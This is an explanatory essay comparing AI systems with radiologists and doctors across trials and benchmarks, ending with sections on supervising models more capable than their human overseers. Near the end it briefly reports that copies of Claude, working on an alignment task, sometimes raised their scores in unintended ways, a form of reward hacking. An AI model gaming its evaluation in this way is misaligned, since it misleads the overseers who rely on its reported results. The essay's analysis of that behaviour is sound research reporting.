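The strongest trial of AI in breast screening is MASAI, in Sweden, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also helped the radiologists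 find suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
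| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The higher sensitivity is statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would otherwise have been found at the next round or never caused symptoms. Finding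 those raises sensitivity without helping the patient much. But the AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had reached stage T2 or above (38 against 48), which is consistent with AI catching dangerous tumors earlier.

MASAI tested radiologists using AI, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do. A program that was worse than a radiologist overall could still improve the results if it flagged cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

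Other studies of AI alone have had results similar to PI-CAI's. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, the pooled AUC in reader studies of ordinary mammograms was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. Compared with radiologists' readings from real screening programs, AI performed about as well. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, for example, AI found 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist 68.6%, at the same specificity. In ScreenTrustCAD, which ran AI alongside radiologists during actual screening, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

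### Whether experiments are unfair to radiologists

An obvious explanation for this pattern is that radiologists do worse in experiments than at work. They may have to use unfamiliar software, and they know that a mistake will hurt nobody. Cancer is also far more common in the experiments. It affected a third of the patients in PI-CAI's experiment, but fewer than 1% of the women in MASAI, where radiologists were doing their normal work.

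The evidence doesn't show how much each of these matters. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a second PI-CAI experiment, compared radiologists reading with and without AI. AI assistance significantly improved their AUC, sensitivity and specificity. But according to Consultant360, the radiologists used a controlled viewing platform instead of their own workstations, so this study has the same weakness.

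Comparisons with routine readings avoid the artificial conditions, but they can favor the radiologists because, as noted above, the cancers that radiologists miss are the hardest for researchers to count. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after the program has passed a mammogram as clear, give some idea of what these comparisons leave out. In the Norwegian study, the AI gave its highest score to 40% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, compared with about 9% of those from women without cancer.

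The AI might not have found these cancers in practice, because recalling every woman with the highest score would mean recalling about 9% of healthy women, while the first radiologist flagged only 2.4% of them. When the AI was also limited to flagging 2.4% of healthy women, it found no more cancers than the radiologist did.

Missing patient history is a better-supported objection in prostate imaging, because the radiologists who had it matched the AI. But the AI had no more of the history than age, PSA and prostate volume, and might also improve with the rest. The AI currently outperforms a radiologist who has only the scan and roughly equals one who works as radiologists normally do, which is the relevant comparison for a patient.

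### General-purpose models

The programs above each do one job. General-purpose models, which answer questions on any subject, have done worse against radiologists at reading images. A team at Ashoka University in India made a test of 50 difficult cases called *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. In September 2025, qualified radiologists got 83% right, radiologists in training 45%, and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%.

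Models improved quickly after that. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, according to Aigazine's *AI Models Score 0.51 vs Human Radiologists 0.83 in Diagnostic Accuracy Test*. CRASH Lab announced that the model had overtaken the trainees (*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

A larger version followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. People and models must state their confidence in each diagnosis, and may answer that they don't know. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points and the best model 758. The scores take confidence into account, so they can't be compared with the earlier percentages. Many of the models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, a particular problem for anyone deciding when to trust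 them.

Results here also depend on the test. OpenAI's o1 got 59% of the quiz questions from a 2024 radiology conference right, about as many as two senior radiologists (AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*). Its successor, o3, did worse than trainees on the 50 cases. The Ashoka team picked those cases for their difficulty, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would do on routine scans. Specialists were still ahead on the hardest images in 2026, but the gap is closing fast enough that they may not keep their lead.

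### When experts supply the correct answer

The October 2026 study had to use panel labels for patients without a biopsy, and many other medical datasets have only panel labels. These labels can't show that a model was right where the panel was wrong, but they may still show that it is more accurate than the average expert, even when the true answers are unknown.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, worked out how. Their argument has two parts, and each needs an assumption.

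The first part uses experts' rate of agreement to set a ceiling on their average true accuracy, *a*. Two experts agree whenever both are right. An expert is assumed to be at least as likely as usual to be right about a case when another expert is right about it. Averaged over all pairs of experts, the chance that both are right is then at least *a*². The rate of agreement must also be at least *a*², so *a* can be no higher than the square root of that rate.

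The second part is that the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the panel, assuming that when the panel is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as to repeat the panel's mistake. Any agreement with a correct panel is already a correct answer, so the assumption is only needed for the cases the panel gets wrong.

If the floor on the model's accuracy is above the ceiling on the average expert's, the model must be more accurate than the average expert. PI-CAI's cases have recorded labels, so we can compare the ceiling with the readers' actual accuracy. Two of its readers, chosen at random, agreed on whether a scan was suspicious 73.4% of the time. The square root of 0.734 is 0.857, so the average reader could be right at most 85.7% of the time. The readers' actual accuracy was 68.6%. The ceiling is therefore correct but far above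 their actual accuracy, and a model much better than the average radiologist could fail to reach it.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on 100 pictures of colored shapes, which they had generated themselves and so knew the true answers. Ten people judged which color or shape was the most common in each picture, and both assumptions held. The researchers then applied the method to a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The ceiling for the average person was 87.9%, and the best model agreed with the panel 91.9% of the time. By this method, they could be more than 99.9% confident that the model was better than the average person.

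The first assumption seems safe in radiology. If every PI-CAI reader had the same 68.6% chance of being right on every scan, two readers would agree 57% of the time (0.686² + 0.314²). They agreed 73.4% of the time, so they tended to get the same scans right and the same scans wrong.

The second assumption is much more doubtful, for the same reason. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, it requires the model to be right at least half the time when the panel is wrong. A model that learned from experts' readings has probably learned some of their mistakes. If a kind of tumor looks harmless to radiologists, they will label it harmless in both the training data and the test, and the model's score will count missing it as correct. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of true answers wherever possible. In medicine, that means biopsies or follow-up for at least some of the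 patients the experts judged healthy.

Even a valid certificate covers only accuracy, the overall share of correct answers. Accuracy is of little use when the disease is rare, as with the London program that calls every scan clear. The certificate also compares the model only with the average expert, so a model could earn one and still be less accurate than the panel or its best member.

### Average and best readers

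PI-CAI's 0.86 is likewise a pooled score for 62 radiologists, some of whom were surely better than that. The study is poorly suited to identifying them. A reader who saw 100 scans saw only about 33 significant cancers, so chance alone would move that reader's measured sensitivity up or down by about five percentage points.

The evidence from mammography is better. *ESR Essentials* cites software that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists without access to the women's earlier mammograms. About 40 of the radiologists therefore did at least as well as the software. That is a strong result, but far from outperforming all humans, which Morris and colleagues require of a superhuman system. In practice, the software also has to compete with pairs of radiologists, since many screening programs have two read each mammogram.

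An AI's average accuracy can also hide that it is more reliable on some scans than on others. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used the 400 PI-CAI scans to simulate a workflow in which the AI diagnosed some scans by itself and left the others to radiologists. The AI diagnosed 195 scans, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 94.7%. This suggests that a hospital could use the AI alone for some patients even if it is no better than a specialist on the rest, though radiologists might also do well on those 195 scans if they were the easy ones.

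### Practice without feedback

Radiologists get far more practice at reading prostate scans than eye doctors get at identifying a patient's sex from a retina, but they seldom learn about the cancers they miss. In the three trials used for the 2026 study, between a third and two thirds of patients had a clear scan and no biopsy to check it.

The AI's lead in the experiment may therefore partly reflect better training, as the network's lead did in the retina experiment. The AI learned from over 9,000 scans, each labeled with a diagnosis. Some of those diagnoses had the same gap, because patients with clear scans often had no biopsy, but the researchers also checked hospital records and national registries for later cancers.

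The pattern of mistakes doesn't fit this explanation very well. If the problem were a lack of feedback on missed cancers, the readers would probably miss many of them, but they found 89.4%. Their main weakness was false alarms, which biopsies do reveal, and they raised them for 42% of the men without significant cancer. Still, a radiologist who seldom learns what happened after a clear reading may not find out which suspicious-looking scans are safe to pass, and so may flag too many.

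More experience may not solve this. Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026) describe wide variation in how radiologists around the world interpret prostate MRI. The international screening recommendations in *Prostate Imaging Standards for Screening Magnetic Resonance Imaging (PRISM)* (Mayor, 2026) include accredited centers and minimum reporting requirements for radiologists. Radiologists who read more scans get more practice, but they get little correction unless somebody also follows up the patients whose scans looked clear.

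To measure how much feedback matters, researchers could have radiologists read several hundred prostate scans and learn the outcome after each one, including any cancers found years later. The radiologists and the AI would then read a new set of scans. If the AI's lead shrank, part of its lead in PI-CAI was due to the poor feedback radiologists get at work. If it didn't, there would be stronger evidence that the AI is better at the task itself.

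## Diagnosing from written case records

Outside radiology, doctors mostly diagnose from patients' accounts, examination findings and laboratory results, which a large language model can read once they are written down. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave such records to OpenAI's o1 models and reported "superhuman performance in every experiment". *Science* published a later version in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. In that version, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) dropped "superhuman" from the title and abstract and wrote instead that the model "outperformed physician baselines".

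The new wording is closer to the findings, though it is still too strong for two of the results. The experiments compared the model with groups of doctors, and in one case with two individual doctors, so they could not have shown that it outperforms every doctor.

### Five experiments with older baselines

Five of the study's six experiments reuse cases from earlier research, and the sixth uses the records of emergency-room patients. The table shows the first five, with one split over two rows. All the doctors' scores in it are historical, meaning they come from earlier studies of the same cases.

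| Task | o1-preview | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the disease in 143 published puzzle cases | Correct diagnosis on its list in 78.3% | Lower, on the 101 cases with a human baseline |
| Writing up the reasoning in 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 answers perfect | 28 of 80 for attending physicians, 16 of 72 for residents |
| Listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses in 18 of those cases | Median of 92% listed | No significant difference |
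| Deciding what to do next in 5 cases | Median score of 89% | 34%, or 41% with help from GPT-4 |
| Diagnosing 6 unpublished cases | Median score of 97% | 74%, or 76% with help from GPT-4; no significant difference |
| Estimating probabilities in 5 cases | Similar to GPT-4 | Much more varied |

The puzzle cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of patients who were hard to diagnose. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. The model had to produce a *differential diagnosis*, a list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition. Two internists (specialists in internal medicine) then scored the list from 0 to 5 on the Bond scale, where 5 means the list includes the exact diagnosis.

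This scoring is generous. The model's first choice was correct in only 52% of the cases. For a patient with a skin infection caused by the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*, the model listed anthrax first, tularemia second and the right answer third, and got full marks. The list would have been useful to a doctor, but its first diagnosis was wrong and alarming.

A model may also have seen published cases during training. The training data for o1-preview ended in October 2023, and the model scored 79.8% on cases from before that date and 73.5% on later ones. The difference was not significant, but judging by the percentages, there were only about 34 later cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory. The six unpublished cases avoid this problem because their owners have kept them private to prevent it.

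The experiment on written reasoning produced one of the widest gaps. Attending (fully qualified) physicians got a perfect score on 35% of their answers, and the model did on 97.5%. But the scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a busy doctor who reaches the right conclusion and writes only two lines about it can score low.

The same caution applies to the five cases about what to do next. Graders gave points for each item on a rubric that 25 experts had helped develop, and a model that writes long answers will tend to cover more items. The model's lead over doctors using ordinary references was 48 percentage points, which seems too large to be due to thoroughness alone. The confidence interval, 38 to 59 points, makes the result look more certain than it is. It was 32 to 66 in the preprint and probably narrowed because the researchers asked the model about each case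 three times. Repetition gives a better estimate of how the model handles those five cases, but not of how it would handle others.

### The results without a clear lead

A cannot-miss diagnosis is one that could kill or seriously harm the patient if the doctor overlooks it, such as a heart attack in someone with chest pain. The researchers counted how many of these the model listed when it knew only what a patient had reported on arrival. Its median of 92% was not significantly higher than the figure for attending physicians, residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) or GPT-4, though 18 cases are too few to show that they were equally good. Of the five experiments' measures, this is arguably the most important for patient safety.

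On the six unpublished cases, the model scored an estimated 20.2 points higher than doctors using ordinary references, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9). The model quite likely has a real advantage here, but six cases are too few to establish it.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that o1 did not clearly improve on earlier models in either result. Both results also show no significant advantage over doctors, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the model outperformed them in all experiments.

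The abstract also mentions a baseline of "hundreds of physicians". Most of them, 492, were in the experiment on probabilities, where they estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The correct answers came from published research. The model was modestly better than GPT-4 overall, and much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians on one question about the heart. Fewer doctors took part in the experiments where the model had its largest leads. The five cases about what to do next, for instance, had 92, half of whom could use GPT-4.

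### The emergency-room patients

For the sixth experiment, the researchers randomly selected 80 patients from two weeks of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. The hospital had admitted all of them to a general medical ward or intensive care. The *Science* paper reports on 76 of them and the preprint on 79, with nearly the same results.

The researchers cut off each patient's record at three points. The first version, from triage, held little more than age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint and a nurse's notes. The second added the emergency doctor's findings, test results and reasoning. The third added the notes of the team that admitted the patient. The o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two internists each read every version and listed up to five possible diagnoses. The internists had not treated the patients and saw only the text that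 the models saw.

The table shows how many of the 76 lists included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Brodeur and colleagues emphasize that the model's lead was widest at triage, where doctors have the least information. This is true of its lead over the first doctor, but its lead over the second was slightly wider at the next stage, at 15 cases compared with 13 at triage.

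Part of the model's early lead may reflect the internists' lack of practice at the task. Internists don't normally name a final diagnosis from a triage nurse's notes, but they do work out what is wrong with patients who have just arrived on a medical ward, and at that stage the better internist was only two cases behind the model. The gap may instead have narrowed because the later records contained other doctors' conclusions, which made the cases easier for everyone. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Emergency physicians, who are used to working with very little information, would have been a better comparison at triage.

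### What 76 cases and two doctors can establish

A score of 51 out of 76 has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But the model and the doctors judged the same patients, so the comparison depends on the cases that only one of them got right.

At triage, the model was right on nine more cases than the first doctor. That lead could be fairly strong or fairly weak evidence, depending on how many cases only one of them got right. Suppose the model alone was right on 13 cases and the doctor alone on 4. If each was equally likely to be the one who was right, a split at least that uneven would happen about 5% of the time. If the counts were instead 19 and 10, the figure would be about 14%.

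The researchers found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission, where the lead of two cases, 62 to 60, could easily be due to chance.

Adding more cases would not make up for testing only two doctors. If half of all internists were better than the model, two chosen at random would both be worse than it a quarter of the time. The two doctors also differed from each other by seven cases at the second and third stages, nearly as much as the model's eight-case lead over the better doctor at the second stage. The experiment is good evidence that o1 gave better early second opinions than these two internists, but only weak evidence about internists in general.

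Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives the example of a hospital patient with lupus, an immune disease. The patients were real, but the test took place after their treatment, and nobody acted on the model's answers.

### Doctors as graders

In PI-CAI, the study of prostate scans, a tissue sample usually settled whether a reader was right. Here, scoring required judgment about, for example, whether "pneumonia" is very close to "pneumonia with sepsis". For the emergency-room patients, two internists from the research team read each patient's whole record, including later visits, agreed on a final diagnosis, and then scored the lists. The reference standard is therefore partly a recorded label and partly a panel label.

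The two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists, with a κ of 0.51. The statistic κ (kappa) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means two graders agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If they would agree half the time by chance but agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Values around 0.5 usually count as moderate agreement. The study's other experiments gave partial credit when two scores were close, and the 54% and 0.51 are consistent only if this one did too.

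Agreement between graders varied a lot across experiments, with κ at 0.89 for written reasoning, 0.66 for the puzzle cases and 0.42 for the six unpublished cases. For the model's choice of the next test, κ was only 0.26 although the graders agreed on 87% of the cases. Nearly every choice got top marks, so two graders would have agreed most of the time by chance.

Moderate agreement between the graders is less damaging than it sounds, because random grading errors tend to shrink a lead. Suppose the graders confuse "very close" with "not close enough" on a share *e* of lists. A participant who deserves a score of *p* then gets *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, which equals *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, so any difference between two participants is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With 10% of lists misgraded, a true lead of 15 points would on average look like 12. The two graders also settled their disagreements by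 discussion before anyone counted the results.

A bias toward one side would be more serious, so the researchers hid who had written each list. Software reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out the abbreviations. An emergency doctor compared 100 of the lists with the originals and found one error. The two graders could record a guess about whether a person or a model had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, and Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful.

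The blinding was probably a little weaker than that for the first grader, who identified the source correctly 15.2% of the time. If that is a share of all the lists, the grader guessed on 16.4% of them and was right more than nine times in ten. This leaves some room for bias, but not much, because the grader could not tell where the great majority of the lists came from.

The five older experiments guard less well against grading bias. The researchers describe no blinding for these experiments, and new graders marked some of the model's answers, while the doctors' scores came from the original studies. A slightly more lenient grader could account for a difference of a few points, but hardly for one of 48.

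### A case that unfolds step by step

In most of these tests, the model reads a finished account of the case. In practice, doctors have to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built a benchmark for these decisions, and Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe it and the code in *SDBench*. *Science* published the study in October 2026.

The system being tested starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order tests or commit to an answer. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and replies with only what the system asked for. If the system orders a test that the patient never had, the gatekeeper invents a realistic result, because a missing one would hint that the patient's doctors had seen no reason to order the test. A third model, the judge, compares the final answer with the true diagnosis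 and scores it from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests.

Microsoft's own system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors who discuss the case, as the Chinese technology column *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026) explains. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests per round, and "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth doctor monitors the cost, and the fifth checks for inconsistencies.

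The column describes a patient who had been falling for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone concentrated on the nerves, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's stomach-bypass surgery and lack of fruit in the diet. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. The researchers found that GPT-5 and the older o3 sometimes stuck to their first idea, which the challenger is meant to prevent.

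The Korean news report 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with textbooks and the internet |
| Emergency admissions at US hospitals | 80% | 47% |

Microsoft also told reporters that MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of testing to between a third and a half of the cost with existing systems. Its tests also cost less than those the doctors ordered, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026). Cost is an important check on the accuracy figure, because a system could otherwise score well by ordering every available test.

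### Which doctors MAI-DxO beat

Microsoft advertised MAI-DxO as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors. That figure compares it with doctors who had to work from memory, which no doctor has to do with a puzzling case. Compared with doctors who could look things up, MAI-DxO was 2.3 times as accurate.

The doctors' specialty matters more. They were internists and generalists, and 박 reports that the news site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams handle such cases in real hospitals. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) made a similar point. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, so a generalist may never have seen a patient with the disease. Generalists regularly diagnose patients, but they don't practice diagnosing these diseases without help. They would normally recognize that something is odd and refer the patient to the right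 specialist.

The result on emergency admissions is therefore more informative, though it got less attention. These cases come from ordinary hospital records, and the doctors did better on them. MAI-DxO still had a large lead of 33 points, compared with 47 points on the journal cases over doctors who had references. Only approved researchers can access the hospital records, so the model is also less likely to have seen them in training than cases from a famous journal.

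A smaller concern is that Nori and colleagues report results on the test and validation cases combined. Developers normally use validation cases to choose between versions of a system, so including them can inflate the score, though this is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

The evidence supports the claim that the system is much better than a lone generalist at solving a written case. This is narrower than the claim by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, that the result is an important step toward medical superintelligence. The evidence doesn't show whether the system beats the specialists who would see these patients. A good test of that would let a generalist start each case and then consult any specialist they chose, with the same cost limits and gatekeeper.

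### What a written case leaves out

Dominic King, who leads the health team at Microsoft AI, argues that step-by-step cases are a more realistic test than the multiple-choice questions researchers usually give AI. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary", he told Lapid. His defense of the design is fair because ordering tests one at a time is much closer to a doctor's work than reading a finished summary.

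But the gatekeeper still answers from an account that doctors wrote after they had examined the patient, usually when they already knew the diagnosis. Its answers have none of the gaps in a patient's memory, such as when the pain began, and they describe a rash in the words a dermatologist would use. Much of the skill in seeing patients is turning a confused story into a description like that, and the simulation gives every participant the finished description. This helps the doctors too, but it removes a part of the job that they practice every day and the model doesn't.

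Brodeur and colleagues raise the same problem. Their study covers only text, while doctors also notice how distressed a patient sounds and look at the scans themselves. They add that models may do worse on messy data than on cases clinicians have cleaned up. Their emergency-room experiment partly addresses this, because they took the notes directly from the hospital's records without tidying them. But nurses and doctors who had met the patient had still written those notes.

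Models can now interpret sound and images as well as text. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had a model manage virtual patients in a medical simulation, interpreting text, audio and scans in real time. It stabilized patients and solved complex cases. They compared its performance with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students and with an expert emergency physician. The study shows that a model can manage a simulated acute case from start to finish, but because it used only four scenarios, it provides much weaker evidence about how the model compares with experienced doctors.

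The main job of doctors in an emergency department is to decide who needs treatment immediately, who needs a bed and who can go home, rather than to name the disease. They often have to decide before anyone knows the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues accept this and describe their experiment as a proof of concept. The experiment also included only patients sick enough to be admitted to the hospital, so it can't show whether the model would recognize when someone has nothing seriously wrong. A model that diagnosed a grave illness in everyone could do well on these 76 patients and still cause healthy people to be admitted unnecessarily.

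Another study from Harvard Medical School seems to contradict the good results for lists of diagnoses. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues tested recent models on several parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities. The two findings may be compatible, because the Bond scale measures only whether the right disease is on the list, while a good differential diagnosis should also include the other diseases that a doctor must rule out. o1-preview had no clear advantage over doctors at including those other diseases. However, the models' poor scores don't mean that doctors would score better.

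### From records to patients

The o1 model is two years old. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do as well or better, and MAI-DxO's results fit that expectation, although it was tested on different cases. A repeat of the emergency-room experiment with a current model would probably show a larger lead, but it would still only compare diagnoses made from written records.

Both teams want *prospective* trials, in which researchers follow patients from the time a doctor or a model first assesses them. Brodeur and colleagues want such trials to measure safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. Lapid reports that Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, which supplied the emergency-room records, to test how well Microsoft's tool can triage patients in the waiting room. 字母榜 adds that patients will interact with the system directly, so it will have to take their histories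 itself.

Triage is a good choice for a trial because the hospital can see within a few days which patients needed urgent care and how long they waited for it. The trial would also include patients who turn out to be well enough to go home, who were missing from the earlier experiment. If the researchers assign patients at random to triage with or without the tool, as EAGLE did with teams of clinicians, they can count the emergencies each method misses and the beds it wastes.

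## What each claim shows about supervising more capable systems

Google's retina network learned from each patient's registered sex, so nobody had to judge whether its answers were right. It would have scored 0.97 even if no person could learn to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether people can supervise a system that is better than they are.

Many models that beat specialists also aren't evidence of good human supervision. The prostate AI in PI-CAI, for example, learned mainly from biopsies and follow-up. But researchers can run a useful experiment on a task that experts practice. Radiologists can label prostate scans fairly well, though not perfectly, so researchers could train a model on those labels alone, hide the biopsies until the end, and then use them to check whether the model had become better than the radiologists. This experiment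 wouldn't work for identifying a patient's sex, because eye doctors who haven't been taught to do so can't provide useful labels.

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) makes a similar distinction. The program AlphaGo Zero plays moves in the board game Go that top players might not even recognize as good. But Cotra considers it a poor case for studying supervision, because the rules determine who won, and that signal is enough to train the program to its full strength. Registered sex gives the retina network the same kind of signal. Cotra considers "fuzzy" tasks such as giving health advice better cases, because no simple rule supplies the answer and the model may know more than the people judging it.

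### Students and weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this kind of experiment at OpenAI, with a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling, the best it could do. Their measure of success is

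performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A result of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A negative result means that the student does worse than its supervisor, as happened with one method on a set of yes-or-no questions in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

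In an invented example, radiologists judge whether each of 1,000 scans shows cancer, and biopsies later show they were right about 800. One model learns from radiologists' labels on other scans, and a second copy learns from biopsy results.

| | Right, of the 800 scans radiologists got right | Right, of the 200 they got wrong | Total right | Agrees with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 800 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |
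| Student, trained on radiologists' labels | 780 | 80 | 860 | 900 |
| Ceiling, trained on biopsies | 780 | 140 | 920 | 840 |

The student has recovered half of the gap, (860 − 800)/(920 − 800). It corrected 80 of its teachers' mistakes and repeated the other 120.

The last column shows how using the opinion of the radiologist panel as the answer key would hide this, because the student would score 90% and the better model only 84%.

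### How much of the gap students recovered

Burns and colleagues got their best results on 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors but sometimes more than 40% when the supervisor was closer to them in size.

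Students did worst at predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This is worrying because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave as people want.

A student model can surpass its teacher because it has already learned a lot. Burns and colleagues explain that the labels only have to specify the task, since a large model can already understand language. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers a related explanation, that the student and teacher have learned different things. A student that starts at 60% can therefore learn from a teacher at 70% and finish at 75%.

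The main danger is that the student learns to predict its supervisor's labels instead of the correct answers. With unlimited labels, it should copy the supervisor perfectly and be no more accurate. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes.

They reduced the problem by changing the training objective to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change didn't help in every setting, and it sometimes made results worse when the student and supervisor were close in size.

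Later theoretical work also finds limits. In the framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the truth even with unlimited data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the supervisor's quality and excessive training on its labels as the two main constraints.

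In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reported that two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

This is strong evidence that AI can do research on supervision, but weaker evidence that supervision works. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the copies of Claude could send their attempts to a server for scoring. That scoring depends on knowing the correct answers, and someone supervising a system that is better than every expert may have no such server. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes raised its score in unintended ways, and the results vanished in production, according to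 The Decoder's headline.

### Mistakes that doctors share

How far a model can surpass the doctors who label its training data depends on the kind of mistakes those doctors make. If the mistakes are random, more data can make up for them. Mislabeling a share *e* of scans at random multiplies the difference between sick and healthy patients' labels by 1 − 2*e*, as with the random grading errors discussed earlier. Detecting this smaller difference equally clearly takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels, or about 2.8 times as many if doctors mislabel 20% of scans.

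If doctors all mislabel the same kind of tumor, training a model on more of their labels only reinforces the mistake. Doctors make both shared mistakes and mistakes that vary from doctor to doctor, as the PI-CAI readers did.

Studies of medical images fit this picture, though none of those below is a full weak-to-strong test. In *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019), a network learned from individual radiologists' labels. It scored 0.861 when graded against the majority vote of three radiologists, significantly higher than when graded against the kind of label it had learned from. On the X-rays where all three agreed, which were probably easier, it scored 0.945. The network had apparently averaged away some of the individual mistakes. But a panel's majority vote can include mistakes that radiologists share, so the study can't show whether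 the network corrected any of those.

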